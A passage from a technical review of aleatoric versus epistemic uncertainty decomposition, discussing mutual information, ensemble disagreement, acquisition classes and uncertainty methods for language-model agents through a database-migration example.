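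For the migration script, let $X=0$ be a test environment with the timing fault of the RANDOM case. Let $X=1$ be the live server of the UNKNOWN case, where $J=1$ denotes the version on which the script always fails. The agent can run the script in the test environment any number of times, and has to predict what will happen on the live server.

Before any test runs, the agent's prediction for the live server has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing $J$ would reduce that entropy to zero, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term, which is the mutual information between the outcome and $J$, is 1 bit. If the agent then carries out $n$ test runs, any particular sequence of failures and successes has probability $(1/2)^n$ whether $J$ is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the probability of each value of $J$ at 0.5, and the epistemic term stays at 1 bit however large $n$ is. A single run on the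 live server would reveal $J$ and reduce the term to zero.

Mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, counts this entire bit as epistemic. But the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that disappears with more training data, and no amount of training data reduces this bit, so the definition excludes it. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, the bit must then be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is zero under the same measure. Anyone who wants to keep the two-way division has to give up either the measure or the definition.

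Young's solution is to say which data are available. An acquisition class is a set of plans for collecting further observations, including the plan to collect none. Let $U$ be the present epistemic uncertainty, as given by the mutual information, and let $U_A$ be the lowest expected value that the plans in class $A$ can bring it to, with no limit on the number of observations. Comparing the usual data with a wider class gives three parts:

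| Part | Size | What removes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Entropy that remains when $J$ is known | Nothing within the model | 0 bits |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | $U - U_{\text{usual}}$ | More of the same data | 0 bits |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | $U_{\text{usual}} - U_{\text{wider}}$ | Data from a different source | 1 bit |

These parts add up to the total only if the wider class can remove all the epistemic uncertainty. If the agent has no access to the live server, $U_{\text{wider}}$ is also 1 bit. This remaining uncertainty comes from ignorance, but this agent can't reduce it any more than it could reduce noise.

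### Test runs and live observations

Young's noisy version gives the live server an error rate of 0.1, so the script fails on 10 per cent of runs on one software version and 90 per cent on the other. This is the mixed case from the earlier tables. Young measures entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats (1 bit), of which 0.325 nats are aleatoric and 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) are epistemic.

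Test runs again leave the epistemic part unchanged, because both versions predict the same results in the test environment. After $k$ independent runs on the live server, the expected epistemic uncertainty is at most $\rho^k$, where

$$\rho = 2\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.6$$

$\rho$ measures how much the two hypotheses' predictions overlap. It would be 0 if a single observation always distinguished the hypotheses, and it is 1 in the test environment, where their predictions are identical. After five live runs, the bound is $0.6^5 = 0.078$ nats. This bound is loose. The third column below gives the exact values, calculated by averaging over every possible set of results.

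| Observations | Epistemic nats left after test runs | Epistemic nats left after live runs | Young's upper bound for live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.041 | 0.216 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.013 | 0.078 |

To find out whether a risky migration is safe, an agent would do better to query the software version than to run the migration five times on a live database. The query is read-only, so it changes nothing on the server, and it removes all 0.368 nats at once because it reveals $J$ directly. The remaining 0.325 nats come from the 10 per cent error rate, and knowing the version does not reduce them.

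A real test environment might sometimes reproduce the live configuration by chance, so Young also considers training data in which a small fraction of observations come from the relevant region. If that fraction is above zero, enough data will remove the epistemic uncertainty, so the strict contradiction applies only when the fraction is exactly zero. The practical difficulty remains, because the number of runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the fraction that match. If one test run in a thousand matches the live server, Young's lower bound shows that at least 0.092 nats of epistemic uncertainty remain after 781 runs, and an exact calculation gives about 0.23.

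Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, would not expose the problem. If half of all live servers run each version, a prediction of 0.5 matches the overall failure rate. Young offers a different check, based on a proof that data carrying no information about $J$ cannot lower the epistemic term on average. If the term falls by a statistically significant amount as data accumulate, the data must be informative. In simulations, the test found a significant fall in all ten trials with informative data and in none of the ten with uninformative data. But the absence of a significant fall does not show that the data are uninformative, because the term might be falling too slowly to detect. The test also needs a reliable estimate of the epistemic term, which Young argues ensembles do not provide.

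### When an observation raises epistemic uncertainty

The same paper derives the exact value of any observation $Z$ for predicting an outcome $Y$. The mutual information between $J$ and the pair $(Y, Z)$ is the same whether one counts $Y$ first or $Z$ first:

$$I(J;Y) + I(J;Z \mid Y) = I(J;Z) + I(J;Y \mid Z)$$

Rearranging gives the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty:

$$I(J;Y) - I(J;Y \mid Z) = I(J;Z) - I(J;Z \mid Y)$$

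The first term on the right is the information the observation gives about $J$. The second is the information it would still give to someone who already knew the outcome. Suppose $J$ includes the server's location as well as its version, and the location has no effect on the script. A query for the location has a large first term, but the second term cancels it. The data-selection rule that Depeweg and colleagues used includes only the first term.

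The second term can also be the larger one, in which case the observation raises epistemic uncertainty. Young's example has two independent fair bits, $J$ and $Y$, and a sensor that reports whether they are equal. In the migration example, suppose the script fails if the server is in strict mode and works if it is in lenient mode. The agent knows neither the mode nor the version, and at first has no reason to connect them. Learning the version would not help it predict the outcome, so relative to the version all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. Then the agent reads in a setup note that on this system the old version always runs in strict mode and the new one in lenient mode. The opposite pairing was equally likely beforehand. Learning the version would now let the agent predict the outcome with certainty, so the epistemic term has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

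The prediction is no worse than before, since its total entropy is still 1 bit. The note made the version relevant, which moved that bit from the aleatoric to the epistemic part. This is an improvement for an agent that can look up the version, but a system that judged each observation by how much it reduced epistemic uncertainty would have counted the note as harmful.

Ordinary training data can have a similar effect. In another of Young's simulations, two candidate models behaved identically within the range of the data but predicted different amounts of variation outside it. As the number of data points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point just outside the range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, because more data made each model's prediction there more precise and so made the two predictions easier to tell apart. Young's description of such data as worth at most zero is true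 only of the epistemic term. On average, further data never increase the total entropy of the prediction, so the aleatoric term must have fallen by at least as much as the epistemic term rose.

### Fixing the model and the acquisition class

Young anticipates the objection that hardly anyone takes "reducible with more data" so literally, and that most researchers mean reducible in principle, by some possible data. If all conceivable data count, the definition agrees with the measure, but an agent can no longer use it to judge whether the data it can collect will help. Young also argues that many working systems depend on the literal reading. Some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and researchers often validate an estimator by showing that its estimates fall as the dataset grows.

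A stronger reply is to state the model and the acquisition class, then use the boundary they determine. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this for language models. They call an uncertainty epistemic if it can be reduced by the available experiments, such as a search, a change to the prompt or a question to the user. Whatever remains after the known sources of information have been used is "effectively" aleatoric. They therefore criticise Hou and colleagues for calling ambiguity aleatoric while proposing to reduce it by asking for clarification.

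In the mixed case, the effective aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit for an agent that has only the test environment and 0.47 bits for one that can also query the version. If timing faults explain the remaining errors, it would be zero for an agent that could also see a scheduler trace in advance. Each figure is correct for the access it assumes, and the agent can compare them to see which form of access would help. The reply therefore makes the distinction usable. It also implies that an epistemic score is not very informative without its acquisition class, and that scores from agents with different tools are not comparable.

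The reply assumes that the agent knows what it could find out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that their method requires someone to propose the possible sources of uncertainty in advance. An agent that has never considered the software version will not include checking it among its experiments, and will attribute the failures to chance. A description of the agent's tools does not solve this, because the agent may have a tool that could read the version and still not realise that the version matters.

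The label may also make no difference to the decision. A report from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) mentions a view among risk analysts that an ambiguous classification is unimportant if it does not affect the conclusions relevant to a decision. The report aims to test this view by classifying the same uncertain inputs in different ways. The view seems right for an agent that has only one available action and cannot check first. It fails for the three copies of the database, where the label changes the risk of losing them all. It also fails for any agent that can choose between a test run and a query, even without considering the resources each requires.

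### When the best available model is wrong

A fixed model may be unable to represent the true rules. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term model inadequacy for the error that remains in the best version of a model after unlimited training. A neural network may be too small, or its design may assume that two linked quantities are independent. Only a more expressive model, not more data, can reduce this error.

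They demonstrate the effect in a simulated hallway called Go-Right. The agent wins a prize if it reaches the far end just as a status light reaches full brightness, and two prize lights then come on together. The hallway's rules are deterministic, but the status light's next state depends on its previous two states, while the agent's world model uses only the present one. When the agent enters the prize location, the best model of this kind gives each prize light a probability of 1/3 of being on. It also treats the two lights as independent, so it gives the prize a probability of only 1/9. Agents that relied fully on this model failed to learn a good policy, but agents that learned by trial and error without a model succeeded.

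Researchers do not agree on what to call the leftover error. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists several rival definitions. One equates aleatoric uncertainty with the risk that the best model in a class still has after infinite data, which would include the error in Go-Right. Another restricts it to the variance of the real outcome for each input, which excludes errors that arise because the model class is too simple. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition would make the error epistemic once the modeller saw how to refine the model. Young's acquisition classes do not cover refining the model, because they contain only ways of getting data.

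Neither disagreement among models nor predicted noise is a reliable sign of model error. Talvitie and colleagues cite an earlier argument that, with enough training, all members of an ensemble may settle on the same inaccurate model, so their disagreement disappears while the error remains. A model that also predicts its own noise will often register the error as extra variance, but the amount can be misleading. When the researchers increased the number of prize lights from two to ten, the predicted probability of the prize fell from 1/9 to 1/59,049. The variance of that prediction fell from about 0.1 to 0.00002, so the model appeared far more certain, although the underlying task was the same. Averaging over several models does not solve the problem either, because, as *The frame problem in quantitative practice* observes, the average covers only the models someone specified.

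Talvitie and colleagues propose using the range of possible results instead of their variance. Their planner calculates the highest and lowest values that a simulated future could have, and gives the model less influence when the two are far apart. An extreme result therefore widens the range by the same amount however small a probability the model assigns to it. They report that the method reliably helped agents decide when to use an inaccurate model. The range still comes from the model, though, so it cannot include an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability.

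## Objections to mutual information and ensemble disagreement as measures of ignorance

An agent that has a good model and knows which data it could collect may still need a measure of its ignorance. The usual measure is mutual information, which is usually estimated by ensemble disagreement. Some critics argue that mutual information would be the wrong measure even if computed exactly, and others argue that ensembles don't estimate it.

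### Requirements for a measure of uncertainty

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, take a second-order distribution as given and ask how any measure of its uncertainty should behave. For an agent's belief about $q$, the true probability that a script fails, their requirements are:

- No kind of uncertainty is ever negative.
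- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the agent knows $q$.
- Epistemic and total uncertainty are greatest when every value of $q$ is equally plausible.
- Spreading the belief out around the same average does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version says that it must raise them.
- Moving the belief towards even odds, without changing its spread, does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty.
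- Moving the belief in any direction, without changing its spread, leaves epistemic uncertainty as it was.

They report that mutual information breaks the requirements about equal plausibility, spreading, and moving in any direction.

Wimmer and colleagues appear to be mistaken in claiming that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same average. If a belief split between 0.4 and 0.6 spreads out to 0.1 and 0.9, the predicted failure probability stays at 0.5 and the mutual information rises from 0.03 to 0.53 bits. It always rises in such cases because the graph of entropy against $q$ is an arch, so moving probability outwards lowers the average entropy but not the entropy of the average. Their example shifts the average from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not test the requirement. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, a team that included four of the five original authors,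 later noted in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that one of the reported violations seems to be incorrect, presumably this one. Total entropy does fail the strict version of the requirement, because it depends only on the average and so stays at 1 bit in the first example.

Mutual information does change when a belief moves. A belief split between 0.4 and 0.6 has 0.03 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and one split between 0.8 and 1 has 0.11 bits, although the two values are equally far apart. Whether this is a fault is debatable. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that for two possible outcomes and plenty of data, mutual information (in nats) is approximately

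$$\frac{\text{variance of the predicted probability}}{2p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true probability. The same doubt therefore counts for more when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. They find this intuitive, since an agent that is unsure about a nearly certain outcome can expect to reduce its uncertainty by learning more.

### The dispute over maximal ignorance

The requirement about equal plausibility has caused more argument. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a new script and finds every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Call this the OPEN case. The predicted failure probability is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, as in the UNKNOWN case. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over all values of $q$:

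$$\int_0^1 H(q)\,dq = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

That leaves 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. In the UNKNOWN case, where the agent is sure that the script either always fails or never fails, the full 1 bit is epistemic.

Wimmer and colleagues consider this ordering backwards. Laplace's principle of indifference is to assign equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility, and Bayesian statisticians commonly use a uniform distribution before they have seen data. The agent in the UNKNOWN case has ruled out every value between 0 and 1, so it knows more about the script than an agent with a uniform distribution, yet its epistemic score is more than three times as high. They conclude that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance".

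Critics also object to the aleatoric figure of 0.72 bits. An operator might have measured thousands of scripts and found their failure probabilities evenly spread between 0 and 1. For that operator, 0.72 bits is the scripts' average aleatoric uncertainty. The agent in the OPEN case has measured nothing, and knows only that the script's aleatoric uncertainty is between 0 and 1 bit. Both have the same second-order distribution, so both get 0.72 bits. Some scholars conclude that a single probability distribution cannot represent complete ignorance, and prefer a set of distributions.

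The uniform distribution has other problems as a representation of ignorance. If an action fails with probability $q$, two independent runs both fail with probability $q^2$. A uniform distribution over $q$ gives an even chance that $q^2$ is below 0.25, so the agent is not indifferent about the result of two runs. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

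The main defence of mutual information is that it measures something useful. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) acknowledges the criticism by Wimmer and colleagues but argues that mutual information captures the core of epistemic uncertainty, which is how much further data could improve the prediction. Designers of experiments call this the expected information gain. On this view, 0.28 bits is the right answer for the OPEN case, because an agent that learned $q$ exactly would usually still face a good deal of randomness. A failure probability of 0.3, for example, leaves 0.88 bits. In the UNKNOWN case, learning $q$ removes all doubt. Kirsch doesn't answer the requirements one by one, but this argument implies that the requirement about equal plausibility is mistaken.

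The disagreement becomes smaller if we consider the information from several runs. In the OPEN case, the first run gives an expected 0.28 bits about $q$. The expected total is 1.03 bits after seven runs and 1.23 after ten, and it grows without limit. In the UNKNOWN case, the first run gives 1 bit and later runs give nothing. So the agent in the OPEN case has more to learn about the script, as Wimmer and colleagues say, while the agent in the UNKNOWN case can improve its prediction of the next run more. That improvement is more relevant to an agent deciding whether to run the script once, and mutual information measures it correctly, but calling it the agent's ignorance about the script is misleading.

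### What variance repairs

Sale and colleagues propose using variance instead. They apply the law of total variance to each outcome separately, counting it as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The epistemic part is then the variance of that outcome's unknown probability, and summing over all outcomes gives an overall score. The table shows the epistemic part for failure alone.

| Belief about $q$ | Predicted failure | Epistemic (bits) | Epistemic (variance) |
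|---|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 (OPEN) | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 0 or 1 (UNKNOWN) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 or 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Variance satisfies the requirement about moving a belief, since the last two rows have the same epistemic variance. It does not satisfy the one about equal plausibility, since the UNKNOWN case still scores three times as high as the OPEN case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already pointed out that a uniform distribution does not maximise variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) overlooks this problem. It lists failure under complete ignorance among the defects of mutual information and states that the variance split has none of them.

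Variance and entropy can both be split to give a separate figure for each outcome, so this practical advantage, which does not depend on these requirements, is not a reason to prefer variance. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, emphasise it in the case of variance, because separate figures help when some mistakes are more serious than others. An agent about to delete a file may not need to know whether it would see "permission refused" or "no such file", but its ignorance of whether the deletion would succeed matters a great deal.

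Wimmer and colleagues raise a further problem for any decomposition in which the parts add up to the total. If an agent that knows nothing should have maximum epistemic and maximum total uncertainty, and both maxima are 1 bit, then subtraction leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even if the script really fails at random half the time. They suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the real randomness. Someone who rejects the requirement about equal plausibility can avoid this argument, but must still accept that the aleatoric figure is an estimate that depends on what the agent knows.

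They observed this dependence in image classifiers. They trained networks on between 1 and 100 per cent of two standard image collections and estimated the uncertainty in two ways, with ensembles of ten networks and with a Bayesian approximation built around a single network. In three of the four combinations of image collection and method, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. More training images do not make the pictures less ambiguous, so the estimate had counted some ignorance as noise. They also blurred the images until accuracy collapsed, and the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low. That result is weaker evidence against the measure, since blurring destroys information that no amount of similar training data would restore.

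### When successful training removes disagreement

Even if the measure is sound, the usual estimator might be wrong. Young proves two theorems about ensembles whose members differ only in their random starting points. The first applies to networks trained on many related tasks to predict from whatever records they are given.

In the mixed case, the script fails on 10 per cent of runs on one software version and 90 per cent on the other. Such networks could be trained on many servers, half with each version, and given only records from the test environment, which don't indicate the version. An ensemble that represented the two hypotheses would have half its members predicting 0.1 and half 0.9. Its disagreement would equal the correct epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats.

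Training reduces the disagreement between the networks without reducing the agent's ignorance of the version. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the actual outcome. Half of all runs fail, so a network that always predicts 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that always predicts 0.1 or always predicts 0.9 has an average penalty of 1.20. Training therefore moves every network towards 0.5, and the better it works, the less the networks disagree. Young's theorem is the general result that if training brings every network to the single best prediction, any reasonable measure of their disagreement falls to zero, whatever the true epistemic uncertainty.

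Young tested this with ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. The true value was 0.368 nats. The average estimate was 0.231 nats early in training, but after 3,000 times as much training it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value. The early estimate was closer only because the networks had not yet lost the differences they started with.

Someone who knows about both versions can set up the training correctly and still get an ensemble whose members all make the same hedged prediction. This failure therefore differs from leaving the version out of the model.

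### When disagreement reflects random initialisation

Young's other theorem covers the opposite situation, in which many different settings of a model fit the data perfectly. Suppose a linear model predicts a migration's running time from the database's size and its number of indexes (lookup tables that speed up searches). If no database in the training records has an index, training never changes the weight on the number of indexes from its random starting value. Members of an ensemble will disagree about a database with one index because they started with different weights.

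If $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights, the variance among the predictions is $\alpha^2$ for a database with one index and $9\alpha^2$ for a database with three. The general formula is

$$\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of the new input $x$ that lies in directions the training data never covered. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 makes the variance a hundred times larger, although the data are the same. The correct value depends on what was plausible beforehand. If the true weights come from a prior distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert P_N x\rVert^2$, so the ensemble is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 models that had 60 parameters and only 20 data points. The median error was 1.9 per cent, and the ensemble variance matched the correct one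 only where $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

How much this error matters depends on how an agent uses the disagreement. In this linear case, disagreement is off by the same factor for every input, so the ensemble still ranks a database with three indexes as less familiar than one with a single index. A correct ranking is enough for an agent that explores wherever disagreement is highest, but one that asks for help whenever disagreement exceeds a fixed limit also needs the scale to be right. The scale comes from a technical setting that the agent's designers probably chose to make training faster.

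Most ensembles fall between the cases covered by the two theorems, because their training stops early and their data determine some predictions but not others. Young argues that disagreement among ensemble members mixes both effects.

### Falling disagreement in larger models

Kirsch found a related collapse as models grow. Suppose each network in a large ensemble predicts either 0 or 1, with equal chances. The variance among single networks is 0.25, but the variance among averages of twelve networks is only $0.25/12 \approx 0.02$. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but most of their disagreement cancels out within each average. Kirsch compared 24 trained image classifiers singly and in groups of up to twelve. With larger groups, the epistemic estimate for unfamiliar images shrank and became somewhat worse at distinguishing them from familiar ones.

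Kirsch hypothesises that a single wide network averages over its own parts in a similar way. In ensembles of ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights. These disagreed nearly as much as ten networks trained separately, which suggests that the wide network contained varied predictions that its output did not show. Kirsch notes that this fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

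The wider digit networks were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so mutual information can still rank inputs usefully when its values collapse. But a threshold tuned on a small model would not carry over to a larger one. An agent that asks for help above 0.1 bits might stop asking after an upgrade to a larger model, even though it knew no more about the servers.

### Errors that the decomposition counts as noise

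Disagreement also misses any error that all members of an ensemble share. In a position paper for ICML, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that current methods count such errors as aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a migration takes 10 minutes on average, with a variance of 1 from real randomness, but a network predicts 13 minutes. If it also learns to predict its own variance, the best value is the average squared distance between its prediction and the outcomes:

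$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(13-10)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} = 10$$

The decomposition counts all of this as noise. If the other networks also predict about 13 minutes, their disagreement is close to zero. The agent would then conclude that migration times are erratic and that more data would not help, when the times are fairly regular and the model is wrong. Similarly, if every network gives a failure probability of 0.7 to a script that always fails, the result is 0.88 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty.

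In the hallway experiment by Talvitie and colleagues, the error arose because the model could not represent the true rules. Jiménez and colleagues show that it can also arise in a network that could represent them. Training on limited data normally includes regularisation, a preference for simple solutions, which can smooth away real detail. The researchers tested an ensemble on a curve whose left side oscillates rapidly with almost no noise and whose right side is smooth but noisy. On the left, the ensemble missed the oscillations and overestimated the noise, and its members disagreed little. They found the same problems in a real dataset.

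They also object that the members of a standard ensemble all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training but not how much the predictions would change with another sample of data. They drew 20 fresh datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The predictions varied more across this larger collection than within an ordinary ensemble. Training on bootstrap samples did not fully close the gap. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, for example with data held back from training.

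The advice to check for bias is sound, but the ensemble's estimate is not always a "lower bound". It is a lower bound on the variation that Jiménez and colleagues measured, which itself includes randomness from training. In Young's linear example, a large $\alpha$ makes the ensemble's estimate far higher than the correct Bayesian one.

### How far the defence of ensembles goes

Jain and Bates offer a more favourable account, in which ensembles work because they capture the larger part of a sound estimate. They prove that a form of the bootstrap that retrains on reweighted versions of the data gives the Bayesian mutual information as the dataset becomes large. They split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to random training. In four tasks with images and news articles, the reweighting part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the size of the training part. Ordinary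 ensembles recovered 83 to 94 per cent of the training part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order (correlations of 0.87 to 0.96).

The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth, that only one setting of its parameters does so, and that training finds the best fit exactly. Jain and Bates concede that the first two assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. If training found a unique best fit every time, the random starting point would make no difference and the part due to training would be zero, but in their experiments that part was the larger one. The theorem therefore does not show that the disagreement ordinary ensembles measure is the Bayesian quantity.

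A stronger defence is to build the ensemble differently. Young's theorem about initialisation provides the remedy, since the ensemble variance is correct when $\alpha$ equals $\tau$. Young credits the method to Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018). One states a prior, draws each member's starting point from it, and anchors training so that each member stays close to its own draw except where the data contradict it. The members are then samples from the Bayesian posterior, so their disagreement estimates the right quantity.

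For the migration times, someone has to estimate how much an index could plausibly change the time. If they choose a standard deviation of 2 minutes, starting weights with that spread give the correct variance of 4 for a database with one index, while a default spread of 1 would give a variance of 1. In the mixed case, the prior has to include both software versions, and each ensemble member has to model one of them instead of learning the average. This rules out the usual practice of training every member towards the single best prediction.

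Such a prior is easy to write down for two versions or one missing weight. It is much harder to write one for a large network, whose individual parameters have no obvious meaning. Jiménez and colleagues call the choice of prior in that case "quite arbitrary".

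## Why the decomposition is disputed for language models

Any better ensemble requires training several models, but an agent based on a language model usually has only one. It often can't access that model's weights either, because the developer offers the model as an online service. Hou and colleagues consider Bayesian networks and conventional ensembles generally impractical or too expensive for language models. Researchers have therefore looked for something easier to vary than the trained model, but they disagree about what to vary and which part of the resulting uncertainty to call epistemic.

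### One set of weights

With a single model, the average prediction $\bar p$ is that model's own prediction $p_1$, so the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition becomes

$$\sum_y p_1(y)\log_2\frac{p_1(y)}{p_1(y)} = \sum_y p_1(y)\log_2 1 = 0$$

All uncertainty then counts as aleatoric. If a language world model gives the migration script a failure probability of 0.5, the decomposition yields 1 bit of aleatoric and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty in both the RANDOM and the UNKNOWN case. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats missing knowledge as noise.

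With a single set of weights, the epistemic part is zero because the calculation assumes those weights are certainly right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures the epistemic part with variance because mutual information has "no tractable estimator" for models this large. But one model gives only one mean, so the variance is also zero, and a nonzero estimate still requires varying the weights.

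Grünefeld and colleagues vary them on paper. They calculate how much the model's prediction would move if its weights were slightly different. Let $g$ be the gradient, which lists how fast the prediction changes with each weight. If every weight is independently uncertain with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction is approximately

$$\sigma^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Computing the gradient takes only one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model. The method takes little compute because it assumes that the weights have equal variances instead of estimating them. But it therefore treats a weight that the training data determined precisely as no more certain than one the data hardly affected. Grünefeld and colleagues offer theoretical support for the assumption, and found that the estimates were more useful for predicting correct answers on some benchmarks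 than on others.

A single model's internal activations may also distinguish noise from ignorance even when its output probabilities do not. Lin and colleagues cite a study by Ahdritz and colleagues in which probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, could separate inherently unanswerable questions from questions that a larger model could answer. The single-model problem is therefore a limitation of applying the decomposition to outputs.

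### Substitutes for a set of models

One substitute is to fine-tune the same language model several times. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) trains five LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, from different random seeds and treats disagreement among the five resulting models as a sign of a knowledge gap. But the five share the original model's weights and the same fine-tuning data, so a fact missing from the original is likely to be missing from all of them. Their disagreement mainly reflects variation between fine-tuning runs, and on trivia questions it predicted wrong answers no better than chance.

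Language models from different developers are more varied, but their disagreement is an imperfect measure of the epistemic uncertainty of the agent's own model, because a weak model may disagree with a strong one that has the right answer. Agreement can also mislead, because agents with similar training histories may share the same errors, as Lin and colleagues warn.

Hou and colleagues tried varying the worked examples in ChatGPT's prompt, using five different sets. The average aleatoric estimate was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, although they expected it to be much higher for the ambiguous ones. They argue that changing the examples does not train the model towards the true distribution, so the five prompts do not represent five plausible models.

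Another option is to paraphrase the question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask for the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour in several equivalent ways and sample answers to each. They call the variation in answers between paraphrases epistemic and the average variation within each paraphrase aleatoric. They reason that a model that had learned to respond to a question's meaning would give the same distribution of answers to every paraphrase.

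Suppose a world model gives the migration script a failure probability of 0.2 under one wording and 0.8 under another. The average, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the remaining 0.28 bits, the epistemic score, come from the wording. This difference shows a defect in the model, because rephrasing a question does not change the server. But the score does not capture ignorance that leads to the same prediction under every wording. In the UNKNOWN case, a model that always predicts 0.5 gets an epistemic score of zero.

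Taparia and colleagues also measure disagreement between paraphrases, but they call it input ambiguity and suggest asking the user for clarification. This interpretation seems doubtful because they chose the paraphrases to preserve the meaning, so a clear question can still get a high score. One of their examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The question scores 0.72, but it is hard to see what a user could clarify.

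Clarifications, unlike paraphrases, change a question's meaning. In Hou and colleagues' method, a language model writes several possible clarifications of a question, such as "'This country' refers to the US". The method adds each one to the question in turn, samples ten answers, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. Disagreement between the clarified versions shows how much the answer depends on what the user meant, which is relevant to deciding whether to ask them. The result depends on the quality of the clarifications, and the method detected ambiguous questions much better with the datasets' own clarifications than with generated ones.

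### How the labels reverse

Let $Y$ be the answer or outcome, $\theta$ the model's weights and $C$ the clarification. The standard decomposition varies the weights:

$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{H(Y\mid\theta)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information and $H(Y\mid\theta)$ is the average entropy that remains for a given set of weights. Hou and colleagues vary the clarification and exchange the labels:

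$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(Y\mid C)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

They made the exchange deliberately. They assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, so any uncertainty that remains after clarification must come from ignorance. They acknowledge that this use of "epistemic" departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on the ambiguity term.

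The assumption fails whenever the outcome is random. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that the "epistemic" term then stays above zero even for a predictor that knows the true probabilities of every intention and outcome. In the RANDOM case with an unambiguous request, the ambiguity term is zero, so the full bit from the timing fault counts as epistemic. An agent that trusted this label would keep looking for information that does not exist.

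An agent could also make the opposite mistake and take the "aleatoric" label on ambiguity to mean "irreducible". It would then not ask the user which database they meant, though one question would resolve the ambiguity.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find the same reversal in Ling and colleagues (2024), who vary the worked examples in a prompt and call the resulting disagreement aleatoric. Hou and colleagues had treated that kind of disagreement as epistemic when they tested worked examples as a substitute for an ensemble.

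| What varies | What disagreement measures | Label for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, in the standard decomposition | How far plausible models differ | Epistemic |
| Clarifications, in Hou and colleagues | Dependence on the user's meaning | Aleatoric |
| Paraphrases, in Cox and colleagues | Sensitivity to wording | Epistemic |
| Paraphrases, in Taparia and colleagues | Sensitivity to wording | Input ambiguity |
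| Worked examples, in Hou and colleagues' test | Sensitivity to the examples | Epistemic |
| Worked examples, in Ling and colleagues | Sensitivity to the examples | Aleatoric |

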